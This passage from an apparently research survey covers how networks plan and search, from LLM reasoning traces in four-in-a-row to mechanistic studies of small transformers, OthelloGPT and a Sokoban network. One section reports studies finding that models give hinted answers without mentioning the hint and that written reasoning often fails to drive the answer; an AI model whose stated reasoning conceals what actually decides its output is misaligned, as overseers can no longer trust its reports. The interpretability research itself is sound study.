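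Another problem is that the model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has settled, and those extra rounds count towards depth without affecting the move. People's fitted depths were between 4 and 6, higher than players' own reports suggest. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the model stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the fitted depths were lower. They also found that they couldn't determine from moves alone how unlikely a change should be before the model stops. More experienced players still had greater fitted depths over a range of settings, so comparisons between players are more reliable than the depth estimates themselves.

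The standard check on a fit like this is to generate moves from a model with known parameters and see whether the fit recovers those parameters. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that this took too much computation. Instead, they fitted the same data twice, compared sessions, and looked at how the other parameters shifted when they removed one. The three summary measures were more reliable than the individual parameters, and reliable enough to test whether experts plan further ahead. They are less helpful for determining which candidates a network discards, because that depends on θ itself.

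The full check is more realistic with AlphaZero agents, since a researcher might need to fit the model to only a handful of them and can generate as many moves as she likes. She can also concentrate on positions where two versions of the model predict different moves. But if both versions predict the same move in every position, as in the earlier alpha-beta example, she can tell which is right only by examining the network's activations.

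## Search written out by language models, and how much of it they use

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a game, this text can include the moves a model is considering and the replies it expects. Van Opheusden and colleagues had to infer these for human players. With a language model, researchers can compare the written search with the move the model then plays, and delete parts of the text to see whether the move changes. Chen, Li and colleagues did this for four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). They found that language models write out replies and counter-replies, but mostly choose as if they had looked only at the position right after each of their own candidate moves.

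### From text to trees

Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404 games. The analysis excludes 13 proprietary models because the companies provide only summaries of their reasoning that omit intermediate steps. The other 14 models produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces, each consisting of the text a model wrote before one move.

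GPT-5 acted as a judge and turned each trace into a tree, under instructions to include only moves that the model explicitly considered. The first level of the tree holds the moves the model considered for itself, the second holds the replies it expected from the opponent, and so on. A simple program that searches for coordinates can't do this, because models also write coordinates when they describe the board. One such program picked out 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader marked 6.3 moves.

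To check the judge, a person read 140 traces, ten from each model, and drew the trees by hand. Chen and colleagues compared the two sets of trees with the formula

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (number of moves in the larger tree).

The similarity was 0.956; missing one move in a tree of ten would give 0.9. Three quarters of the trees matched exactly, and the rest typically differed by a single move. The judge found 97% of the moves at the first level and 84% at the fourth. It also added wrong moves at similar rates, so it didn't make the trees systematically too shallow.

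### Wide trees and deep trees

The deepest line in a trace was on average 1.78 moves long, counting each side's move separately. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Chen and colleagues contrast the overall average of 1.78 with the depths of 4 to 6 fitted to human players, though they advise caution about the comparison. The human depths are estimates that may be too high, while the models' depths are counts of written moves.

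Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two settings with the same weights, and wrote larger trees and won more often at the setting that allowed more reasoning. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play, though a model that reasons more may also read the board more carefully.

The advantage seems to come from breadth, the number of first moves a model considers. In a regression across models, breadth predicted win rate (p = 0.0025), and depth had no detectable effect after controlling for breadth (p = 0.82). The regression could easily miss a moderate effect of depth, because it included so few models and breadth and depth rose together.

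### Four rules for using a tree

Chen and colleagues then compared four procedures for choosing a move from a tree. All four score a position with h(s), a weighted sum of patterns like the one in the human model. They differ in how they calculate V(s), the value of the position after a candidate move.

The full-tree rule scores only the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes the results back up:

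- V(s) = h(s) if the line ends at s
- V(s) = the highest V among the next positions if the model is to move
- V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions if the opponent is to move.

The myopic rule ignores everything after the candidate move, so V(s) = h(s). The discounted rule mixes the two:

V(s) = (1 − g) h(s) + g × (highest or lowest V among the next positions),

where g is between 0 and 1. As in the full-tree rule, V(s) = h(s) where a line ends. Setting g to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule. The no-tree rule also uses V(s) = h(s), but applies it to every legal move, including moves that never appear in the trace.

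Suppose a trace contains exactly the tree from the three-move example, where the opponent's best reply cuts A from 5 to 0, cuts B from 4 to 3, and leaves C at 1.

| Rule | A | B | C | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 0 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Discounted | 5 − 5g | 4 − g | 1 | A if g is below 0.25, B if above |
| Myopic | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| No tree | 5 | 4 | 1 | A, unless an unmentioned move scores higher |

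The discounted rule switches where 5 − 5g = 4 − g, which gives g = 0.25.

Each rule turns its values into probabilities,

P(sᵢ) = exp V(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp V(sⱼ),

where the sum covers the candidates in the trace or, for the no-tree rule, all legal moves. The full-tree rule gives A a probability of 4%, and the myopic rule gives it 72%. If a language model keeps playing moves like A, the myopic rule will therefore have a much better log-likelihood.

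### Which rule predicted the moves

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each of 13 language models, after excluding one that had fewer than 20 usable turns. For all 13, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule, by both log-likelihood and the share of moves predicted correctly. Only the myopic rule predicted the model's move on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 turns where only the full-tree rule did. When they fitted the discounted rule, g was near zero for every model.

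To check that the fitting could tell the rules apart, they generated artificial moves from each rule and fitted both rules to them. For 12 of the 13 models, the rule that generated the moves fit better in both cases. The exception was the model with the least data, 211 turns.

Patterns chosen to describe human players might suit shallow evaluation better than deep evaluation, so Chen and colleagues repeated the fits with a more neutral score, which counts how many pieces each side has in every line of four squares. The myopic rule still had the better log-likelihood for all 13 models. But g was no longer zero for three of them. It was 0.21 and 0.23 for two, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting. In the three-move example, a g of 0.44 is enough to change the chosen move from A to B, so the written replies may meaningfully affect which move at least one model chooses.

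The rules that used a tree also beat the no-tree rule, especially for models that considered few candidates. Chen and colleagues conclude that proposing candidates is the decisive step for these models. But some of the tree rules' advantage comes from how they prepared the data. They excluded turns on which the chosen move was missing from the tree, and the judge counted a move as a candidate even if the model named it only as its final choice. The candidate list therefore always contained the chosen move. With 20 legal moves and two candidates, a random guess is right half the time if it comes from the list and one time in 20 if it comes from all legal moves. This doesn't affect the comparison between the myopic and full-tree rules, since both choose from the same list.

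### Deleting paragraphs

A good fit doesn't show that the text influences the move. Chen and colleagues tested for that influence in three of the models by deleting paragraphs from a finished trace, giving it back to the model, and asking for a move straight away. Claude Opus 4.7 had labelled each paragraph by its role and the moves it covers. On 150 paragraphs that a person also labelled, Claude recovered 98.2% of the moves.

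A branch here means all the paragraphs about one candidate and what follows from it. The table shows how often the move changed in each of the three models.

| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but with paragraphs only about the model's own first moves restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
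| The same, but with paragraphs only about the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves.

The text clearly affects which move the models choose, because deleting the chosen move's branch often changed the move, while deleting another branch hardly ever did. But the models kept their original move in roughly 40% to 68% of turns even after everything they had written in its favour was deleted. They may have chosen it from the board, or from the opening paragraphs, which list threats before the first candidate move appears.

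The evidence against deep look-ahead is less direct than it appears, because the restored paragraphs can include a verdict such as "this move looks strong", which the model may have written after working through the replies. Deleting the replies leaves that verdict in place. A stricter test would delete the replies and make the model rewrite everything after them. If it still reached the same verdicts, the written replies probably weren't needed.

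### How a myopic rule can fit a player that looks ahead

The myopic rule is the shortest of the three rules that use the tree, and it predicts best. But there are several reasons to doubt that the networks compute it.

The scoring function already contains some information about the opponent's next move. After the model moves, it is the opponent's turn, so the multiplier C applies to the opponent's patterns. If C is large, any move that leaves the opponent with three in a row scores badly, even if the model doesn't examine the winning reply. Chen and colleagues found that C was higher in the models that won more games. So a model can block threats even though its rule for using the tree is "myopic".

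The full-tree rule is also at a disadvantage when a trace examines some moves more deeply than others. Suppose move A scores 5 and move B scores 4. A model checks the best reply to A, finds that A is still worth 3, and plays it without checking any replies to B. The full-tree rule compares A's 3 with B's 4 and predicts B, while the myopic rule correctly predicts A. The comparison therefore counts this turn as evidence for myopia, even though the model looked ahead to make sure A was safe. Uneven trees are common. The 140 traces that a person transcribed contained 800 first moves and only 186 replies. The test with artificial moves doesn't address this problem, because those moves came from one of the two rules and not from a player that checks replies only to its top-scoring move.

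The myopic rule also doesn't explain why the language model wrote down some moves and left out others. Someone has to supply the rule with the moves the model wrote, whereas a complete procedure would generate them from the board. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the four rules with a large flexible predictor, as Kuperwajs and colleagues did for people, so even the best rule might miss much of what is predictable.

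The main limitation is that the fits use only the text of the trace, not the network's activations. The network could evaluate moves it never mentions during the forward pass that produces each word. Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a network might write deep lines and then choose a move without using them. For example, its attention may fail to carry values back through a long text, or it may have learned that its predictions become unreliable after a few moves. Choosing between these explanations would require examining the network's internals. Chen and colleagues also studied only one game, and they couldn't see the full reasoning of most of the strongest models in the tournament.

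### Written reasoning and the answer that follows

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. In one common test, researchers put a hint towards some answer in the prompt. Models frequently give the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The review also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to perform the task.

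Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar dependence on difficulty. They trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models were still reasoning. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could read the answer long before a monitor that saw only the text could. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on these questions and up to 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. The smaller cut suggests that more of the text contributed to the answer on the hard questions. The models backtracked or reported a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probes also showed large shifts, so at least some of the visible deliberation follows an internal change.

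Versions of both models played in the four-in-a-row tournament, so a researcher could use the same method there. If a probe could read the final move before the model had written any replies, those replies probably did not decide the move. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a way to check such a result without a probe, by cutting a trace off after each step and sampling the answer. It reports that probes can also detect the point where the answer becomes fixed in several model families.

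Deleting written steps one at a time also gives very different results for different models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) covers 16 models and counts a step as necessary if removing it changes the answer. In tests on sentiment and mathematics, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for general-purpose models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, and 24% on a medical one. A low figure doesn't always mean that the model ignores its text, since another step may contain the same information. The figures for o4-mini count against any general claim that models don't use their written reasoning.

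In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to write reasoning and then name the best move in noughts and crosses. The trained models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and setting, compared with at most 8% before training.

The researchers then measured how clearly the main direction of variation in the activations separated different kinds of boards. In a middle layer of their best model, separation by stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 on their scale during training, while separation by strategic situation, such as having to block, rose only from 82 to 194. The network could still hold strategic information along less prominent directions.

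The behavioural test with rotated and reflected boards is easier to interpret. A model following the rule "complete a line, otherwise block" would pick corresponding moves on such boards, except when several moves tie under the rule. The models picked corresponding moves only 56.7% of the time on boards they had trained on, and 57.7% on new ones. Such ties are common in noughts and crosses, so some mismatches mean little, but the result still makes it unlikely that these models follow a simple rule about lines on the board.

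### Candidate words that never reach the page

A language model can also hold candidates without writing them down. The best-known example comes from a 2025 study of rhyme by Lindsey and colleagues. Jacopin (2026) describes the experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* and tests how far its findings generalize.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second model that represents a network's internal computations as features, many of which correspond to something recognizable, such as a word. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed Claude's prediction for the last word only when the researchers did it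 at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

A reader of the finished poem sees only "rabbit". The experiment is good evidence that Claude chose possible endings in advance and that these influenced the line. It doesn't show how the network compared "rabbit" with "habit", or whether it evaluated "habit" before dropping it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

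Jacopin could not find the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break usually made that word the first word of the new line and did not affect the rhyme. He then used activation patching, which doesn't depend on a transcoder, to copy all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. He treats this as a limit on where the finding applies rather than a refutation of it.

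Model size may explain the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes begin to find rhyme information at the line break as models get larger. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues also changed rhymes by steering, using simpler techniques on many models.

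In the Qwen-3 models, the word planned for the end of a line affected the ending but had little effect on the words leading up to it. If the models had written towards a new rhyme introduced by steering, the middle of the line should have made that rhyme more likely. But with the steering on, they were equally likely to produce it whether the middle came from a steered run or from the original one.

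In four-in-a-row, a tree extracted from text could leave out moves that the network considered, and the breadth Chen and colleagues measured counts only written candidates. A researcher could look for unwritten candidates by training probes on the activations just before a model names its first candidate. If a probe found a strong move that never appeared in the text, she could suppress its representation and see whether the model's choice changed.

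## Small transformers that learned one algorithm, and others that learned many local rules

The methods described so far worked from a network's moves or from the text it writes. Some researchers have instead recovered procedures from the internals of small transformers trained on tasks with exact rules, such as finding a route through a graph. They tested these procedures with patching and causal scrubbing. A few of the networks run a procedure that can be written in four lines, while others reach the right answers through hundreds or thousands of narrow rules.

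### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and each node leads to at most two others. The network reads the tree's edges, then the goal, which is always at the end of a branch, then the root. It has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. It got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorized them, because it trained on 150,000 trees and the researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible ones.

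At a fork, the network has to choose the branch that leads to the goal. It does this by starting at the goal and moving up the tree, which is easier than exploring both branches because every node has only one parent.

In a small example tree, node 9 leads to 1 and 7. One branch continues from 1 to 5 and 13, and the other from 7 to 8, 14 and 4. The root is 9 and the goal is 4. Each layer of the network has one attention head, the part that copies information from one position in the input to another. In the first layer, the head copies the start of every edge to the position of its end, so that later layers can look up an edge by its end. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network makes its choice. The later heads then each move one edge up the tree, from the goal toward the root.

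| Layer | Edge used | Nodes held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 |
| 2 | 14 → 4 | 14, 4 |
| 3 | 8 → 14 | 8, 14, 4 |
| 4 | 7 → 8 | 7, 8, 14, 4 |
| 5 | 9 → 7 | 9, 7, 8, 14, 4 |
| 6 | none, since the climb has reached the root | unchanged |

The network outputs 7 and runs again with 7 as its current position. Written as a procedure, this is:

1. Start at the goal.
2. Find the edge that ends at the present node and move to its start.
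3. Repeat step 2 until you reach the current position, but at most five times.
4. Output the node you visited just before the current position.

This is look-ahead along a single path. The procedure never evaluates node 1, so there is no rejected candidate to explain. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) similarly points out that any two nodes in a tree have at most one path between them, so the task needs little real search.

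Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account in two ways. First, they used a linear probe to read each complete edge at the position of its end node. The probe's F1 score was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it (1 means no errors). Second, they used causal scrubbing to test the head in layer 4. If this head writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. When they swapped these outputs, the network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

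### Paths longer than five edges

Five climbs aren't enough for every tree. In one tree that Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate, the path is 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11, and the only fork is at the root. Climbing five edges from 11 reaches only 15, which doesn't show whether to start with 1 or 7.

The network deals with this by climbing from several nodes at once. It uses positions in the input that it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory, and Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each one starts from some node in the tree and climbs from there. For the tree above, three climbs from each of the following starting points would be enough:

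- the last position holds 11, 10, 12, 6
- one register token holds 6, 0, 15, 13
- another register token holds 13, 5, 1, 9.

The last two layers could then join these stretches at 6 and 13, which leads back to the root through node 1.

The network chooses starting points crudely, based mostly on the register token's position in the input. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a dead end or comes later in the list. The network does this before it reads the goal, so some of the stretches will be irrelevant to the path it needs. These are partial plans that the network may never use, though Brinkmann and colleagues report no step that compares them.

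To test whether the register tokens matter, the researchers replaced the tokens' contents after layer 4 with contents from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that. But the predictions on long paths didn't depend only on the stretches of path stored in these tokens.

The rest comes partly from a heuristic in the last two layers, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own and disfavours dead ends. The goal is at the end of a branch, so a dead-end child other than the goal can't be on the path. This heuristic is the network's closest thing to a pruning rule. It doesn't help in the tree above, since both 1 and 7 have children.

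Scrubbing recovered most of the performance at all path lengths when it left the contributions of the register tokens and this heuristic in place. This result supports the climbing account for the rest of the network, but it is weaker evidence for the description of the parts that weren't scrubbed.

The depth limit comes from doing all the climbing in one forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that finds such paths by writing out each step. To produce the path from root to goal, it writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

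### Merging paths in larger graphs

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so climbing from the goal can also run into forks. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on graphs with up to 41 nodes and one-way edges that never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path between them.

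The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search before it can be sure of the answer. If the right path has five edges and the longest wrong branch has two, the lookahead is 2, because every wrong branch ends within two steps. Most random graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2. A network trained on random graphs did badly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some graphs that difficult. When the researchers generated training graphs with all lookaheads equally common and removed the clues that a shortcut could use, the network became nearly perfect.

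The procedure they recovered is a general version of what the register tokens do:

1. At the position of each node, keep a set of nodes that can be reached from it.
2. In each layer, pick a node in that set and add everything that can be reached from the picked node.

If the network has already encoded that 3 can be reached from 1, and 5 from 3, it can merge the two to get that 5 can be reached from 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, so a few layers can cover long paths. Ye and colleagues use a simplified transformer that triples the distance in each layer. They show that its algorithm is equivalent to computing powers of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes have an edge between them.

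This procedure covers every branch, unlike the climb up a tree. It doesn't prune or compare the quality of plans. It rules out a neighbour of the start only because the goal can't be reached from it.

Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the network's computation without assuming that it used path merging. For a given graph, they changed one attention weight at a time and marked those that affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to find what information each marked weight relied on, and combined the results into a diagram of the computation. They counted a graph as explained if an unbroken series of merges led from every node on the path to the output. Across 2,000 new graphs, they concluded that path merging explains almost all examples for the trained networks. The method did not find path merging in an untrained network, so it doesn't simply find merges everywhere.

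This shows that the merges take place, but it doesn't measure fidelity. Some graphs have several correct next nodes, and the accuracy test accepts any of them. Path merging identifies all of these nodes but doesn't predict which one the network will output.

The short version of the procedure also overstates what the network can do. Five doublings would cover 32 steps, but a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 and nothing longer. The diagrams suggest this is because many merges didn't combine the largest sets available. Training didn't require this, since the network had more layers than its training graphs needed. An accurate description would be longer because it would have to include which merges the network leaves incomplete.

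Among eight-layer networks trained from 14 random starting points for each graph size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks didn't reliably need less training to find the solution. Letting the network write out a depth-first search, in which it follows one branch and backs up at dead ends, made the task learnable with three layers, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that bigger transformers won't learn to search robustly through standard training, though they allow that much larger ones might. Their experiments used small networks trained only on this kind of task, so they provide little evidence about large language models.

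### Arithmetic from thousands of narrow rules

Addition is a useful test of whether a short procedure can describe a network's computation, because we already know a short procedure for adding. It is not action selection, since a sum has one correct answer and there are no options to compare.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the parts that matter. When they replaced everything else with its average value, the correct answer's score kept 96% of its normal strength by their measure. They then looked at individual neurons, each a single number inside a layer that raises the scores of certain outputs when it is high. For each of the four operations, 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough, or about 1.5% of the neurons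 in those layers.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. The rules fall into five types:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range
- it leaves a certain remainder, for example 2 when divided by 5
- it has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place
- the two numbers are equal
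- the result is one of a few unrelated values (for division only).

None of these rules can solve an arithmetic problem alone, but together they can single out an answer. Suppose one neuron promotes results between 150 and 180, another promotes even results, a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth promotes results with a 5 in the tens place. The only number that meets all four conditions is 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

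The researchers used a program to match neurons to rules. If a rule applies to k of the possible prompts, the program takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active, or on which it contributes most to the correct answer. The neuron matches the rule if these prompts and the ones the rule applies to overlap by more than 60%. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

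The 60% threshold is easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow ones. The rule "the first number is even" applies to about half of all prompts, so a neuron with random activity would overlap with it by about 50%. The program also tries many rules on each neuron, including 249 about remainders. The 91% is therefore partly due to how many rules the program tried, and the ablations are better evidence.

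In one ablation, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for a single rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on other prompts. In another, they removed neurons for the rules that a given prompt fit. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules the prompt didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, removing 25 neurons for matching rules from each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage tested.

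These experiments give good evidence that the neurons cause the answers. They don't show how much of the network's accuracy the written rules account for, because the network kept the neurons' real activations throughout. Measuring that would require replacing each neuron with its rule and testing the network on the sums.

Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong fit more of its neurons' rules, on average, than prompts it got right, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower. This suggests that a list of which rules apply to a prompt wouldn't be enough to predict the mistakes. The explanation would also need the size of each neuron's contribution, which would add thousands of numbers.

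The one-line procedure "add the two numbers" predicts 97% of Llama3-8B's answers to addition prompts. It is far shorter than the list of rules, but it doesn't describe how the network produces its answers, and it predicts none of the network's errors.

### Local rules for legal moves in Othello

OthelloGPT, the legal-move predictor with eight layers and 25 million parameters mentioned earlier, also doesn't choose good moves. It trained on random games, which don't favor strong moves over other legal ones. Its input is only the list of moves so far, but a linear probe can read the state of each square from its later layers. Editing that state inside the model changes which moves it predicts.

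In a 2024 interim study, researchers looked for the computation behind these predictions. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Counting only neurons devoted to a single move, the researchers found that neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99). When they counted all neurons and lowered the threshold to 0.9, the share rose to 90.6%, which leaves about 97 patterns without a matching neuron. The network may not check for those patterns, or it may spread the check across several neurons.

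Removing a pattern neuron from the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Removing one from the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%, so those neurons make legal moves less likely. The researchers suspect that this evens out the probabilities, because all legal moves are equally likely in random games.

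The network also uses approximate rules to compute who owns each disc. One of them amounts to "if a player moves to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

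The researchers think OthelloGPT is probably a collection of independent rules, though they can't rule out a short algorithm alongside them. A list of rules may be close to the best this type of network can do. Working out the board move by move can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't feed the finished board state from one move into the early layers that process the next.

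The one-sentence rule that generates all 1,036 patterns shortens the description of the legal-move checks. It doesn't shorten the description of the rules for who owns each disc, because those rules are approximate and their errors don't follow from the rules of Othello.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, suggests that even very small networks can be hard to explain. The networks that ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

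| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

ARC's high standard for full understanding is that the total surprise, under the accounting described earlier, should be no more than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network.

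The smallest network meets this standard. With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one, so the network should switch its answer exactly where the two are equal. ARC split the possible inputs into six regions and worked out a simple formula for the network's output in each. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters took 14 bits, and comparing the two coefficients in four of the regions took another 4. In the remaining two regions, the coefficients have to be equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which took 22 more, for a total of about 40 bits. From this, ARC calculated that the network should err on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to its measured error rate.

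ARC only partly explained the 432-parameter network, which has 16 internal units and reads the list one number at a time. Five of the units track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one recent entry is left out. This inspired ARC to hand-build a network that keeps such a maximum for each of the ten positions and is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match them to units in the hand-built version. ARC's approximate descriptions are also less accurate for the more complex units.

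By this standard, the account of the tree-climbing transformer is also incomplete, even though the network has only 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues show that a procedure recovers most of the network's performance, but ARC would want to derive the network's 99.7% accuracy from its parameters.

### Length, coverage and size of input

| Network | Length of the explanation | How much it accounts for | Larger inputs |
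|---|---|---|---|
| Tree paths | four steps, plus register tokens and one heuristic | close to 100% of performance up to five edges, most of it beyond | not testable, since it has names for only 16 nodes |
| Graph paths | one merging rule, repeated | the merges appear in almost all graphs tested | fails beyond a lookahead of 14 after training up to 12 |
| Arithmetic | five types of rule, 3,200 neurons per operation | 91% of the neurons match a rule | tested only on numbers up to 300 |
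| Othello | 1,036 patterns from one sentence, plus rules for reading the board | neurons match 75% to 91% of the patterns | the board has a fixed size |
| Second largest of two | about 40 bits | the accuracy, including the error rate | each network takes lists of one length |

Only some of the percentages measure the network's behaviour. Recovering 100% of performance under scrubbing is a much stronger result than matching 91% of neurons to a rule, because nobody has shown that the rules would produce the network's answers.

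The network can solve each of the tasks with short mechanisms by repeatedly applying one operation, such as "find the parent" or "merge two sets", that fits in a single layer. Addition with carrying also repeats one operation, but it works on single digits, and Llama3-8B reads numbers up to 1,000 as whole symbols. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads digits separately might work differently. So a short description of a task doesn't guarantee a short description of the network that performs it, and how the input is written may affect which kind of mechanism training produces.

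We could compare the cases more fairly by running each set of extracted rules as a program and counting how often its output matches the network's. The OthelloGPT researchers planned to rebuild their network by hand from its rules, which would make this test possible. For the tree network, the most informative trees would be the 0.3% it gets wrong, about 45 of the 15,000. The four steps alone can't predict those errors, but a program that also included the register tokens' usual starting points and the rule about dead ends might predict them.

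## A Sokoban network whose planning was traced to its weights

Unlike the tree-climbing transformer, which follows a single path, a network that plays Sokoban has to choose between plans, because a box can often reach a target by several routes. Researchers have traced how one such network starts routes, abandons some and settles on one, and they have traced some of this process to individual weights. Taufeeque and colleagues, who did most of this work, believe that no other network this complex has been described in such detail.

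### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban takes place on a small walled grid. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error. Researchers call this training model-free because the networks get neither a model of the game's rules nor a program for exploring future moves. The design that worked best across their tasks was DRC(3,3), short for deep repeated ConvLSTM. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square. The update to each number depends mainly on the 3-by-3 block of squares around it, and the layer uses the same weights everywhere on the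 board. The channels keep their contents between moves, so the network can continue a plan it started earlier.

The levels are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, with four boxes. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for a large network without memory and 56% for a network designed to compute routes. Guez and colleagues also made a medium and a hard set by keeping only levels that an earlier network had failed ten times.

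They argued from its behaviour that DRC(3,3) plans. It copes with new layouts, learns from fairly few levels, and does better with more time. They deliberately left open how it does this, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to copy a planning program almost perfectly. Defining an ability by behaviour is reasonable, but an explanation of the network's choices has to cover what happens inside it.

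### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues gave the network extra time by making the player stand still at the start of a level while the network kept running. With up to ten such thinking steps, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues later trained their own DRC(3,3) network, with 1.29 million parameters, and found a similar gain from six steps:

| Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Solved with six |
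|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the network solved only with extra thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early. The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing a hasty push that makes the level unsolvable.

The network also delays on its own, sometimes moving the player in a small loop without touching a box, although every move slightly reduces the reward. Most of these loops start within the first five moves. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player's next moves matched those it had made after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So the loops usually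 help mainly by giving the network more time to compute.

They also found that the plan improves faster during loops than at other times, but this evidence is weaker. Plans were worse at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere, so they had more room to improve.

### Plans that probes can read

To see the plan, the researchers trained a probe to read the direction in which a box would next leave each square. The probe's F1 score was 86.4% on hard levels, and it predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. A similar probe for the player's movements had an F1 score of 72.3%.

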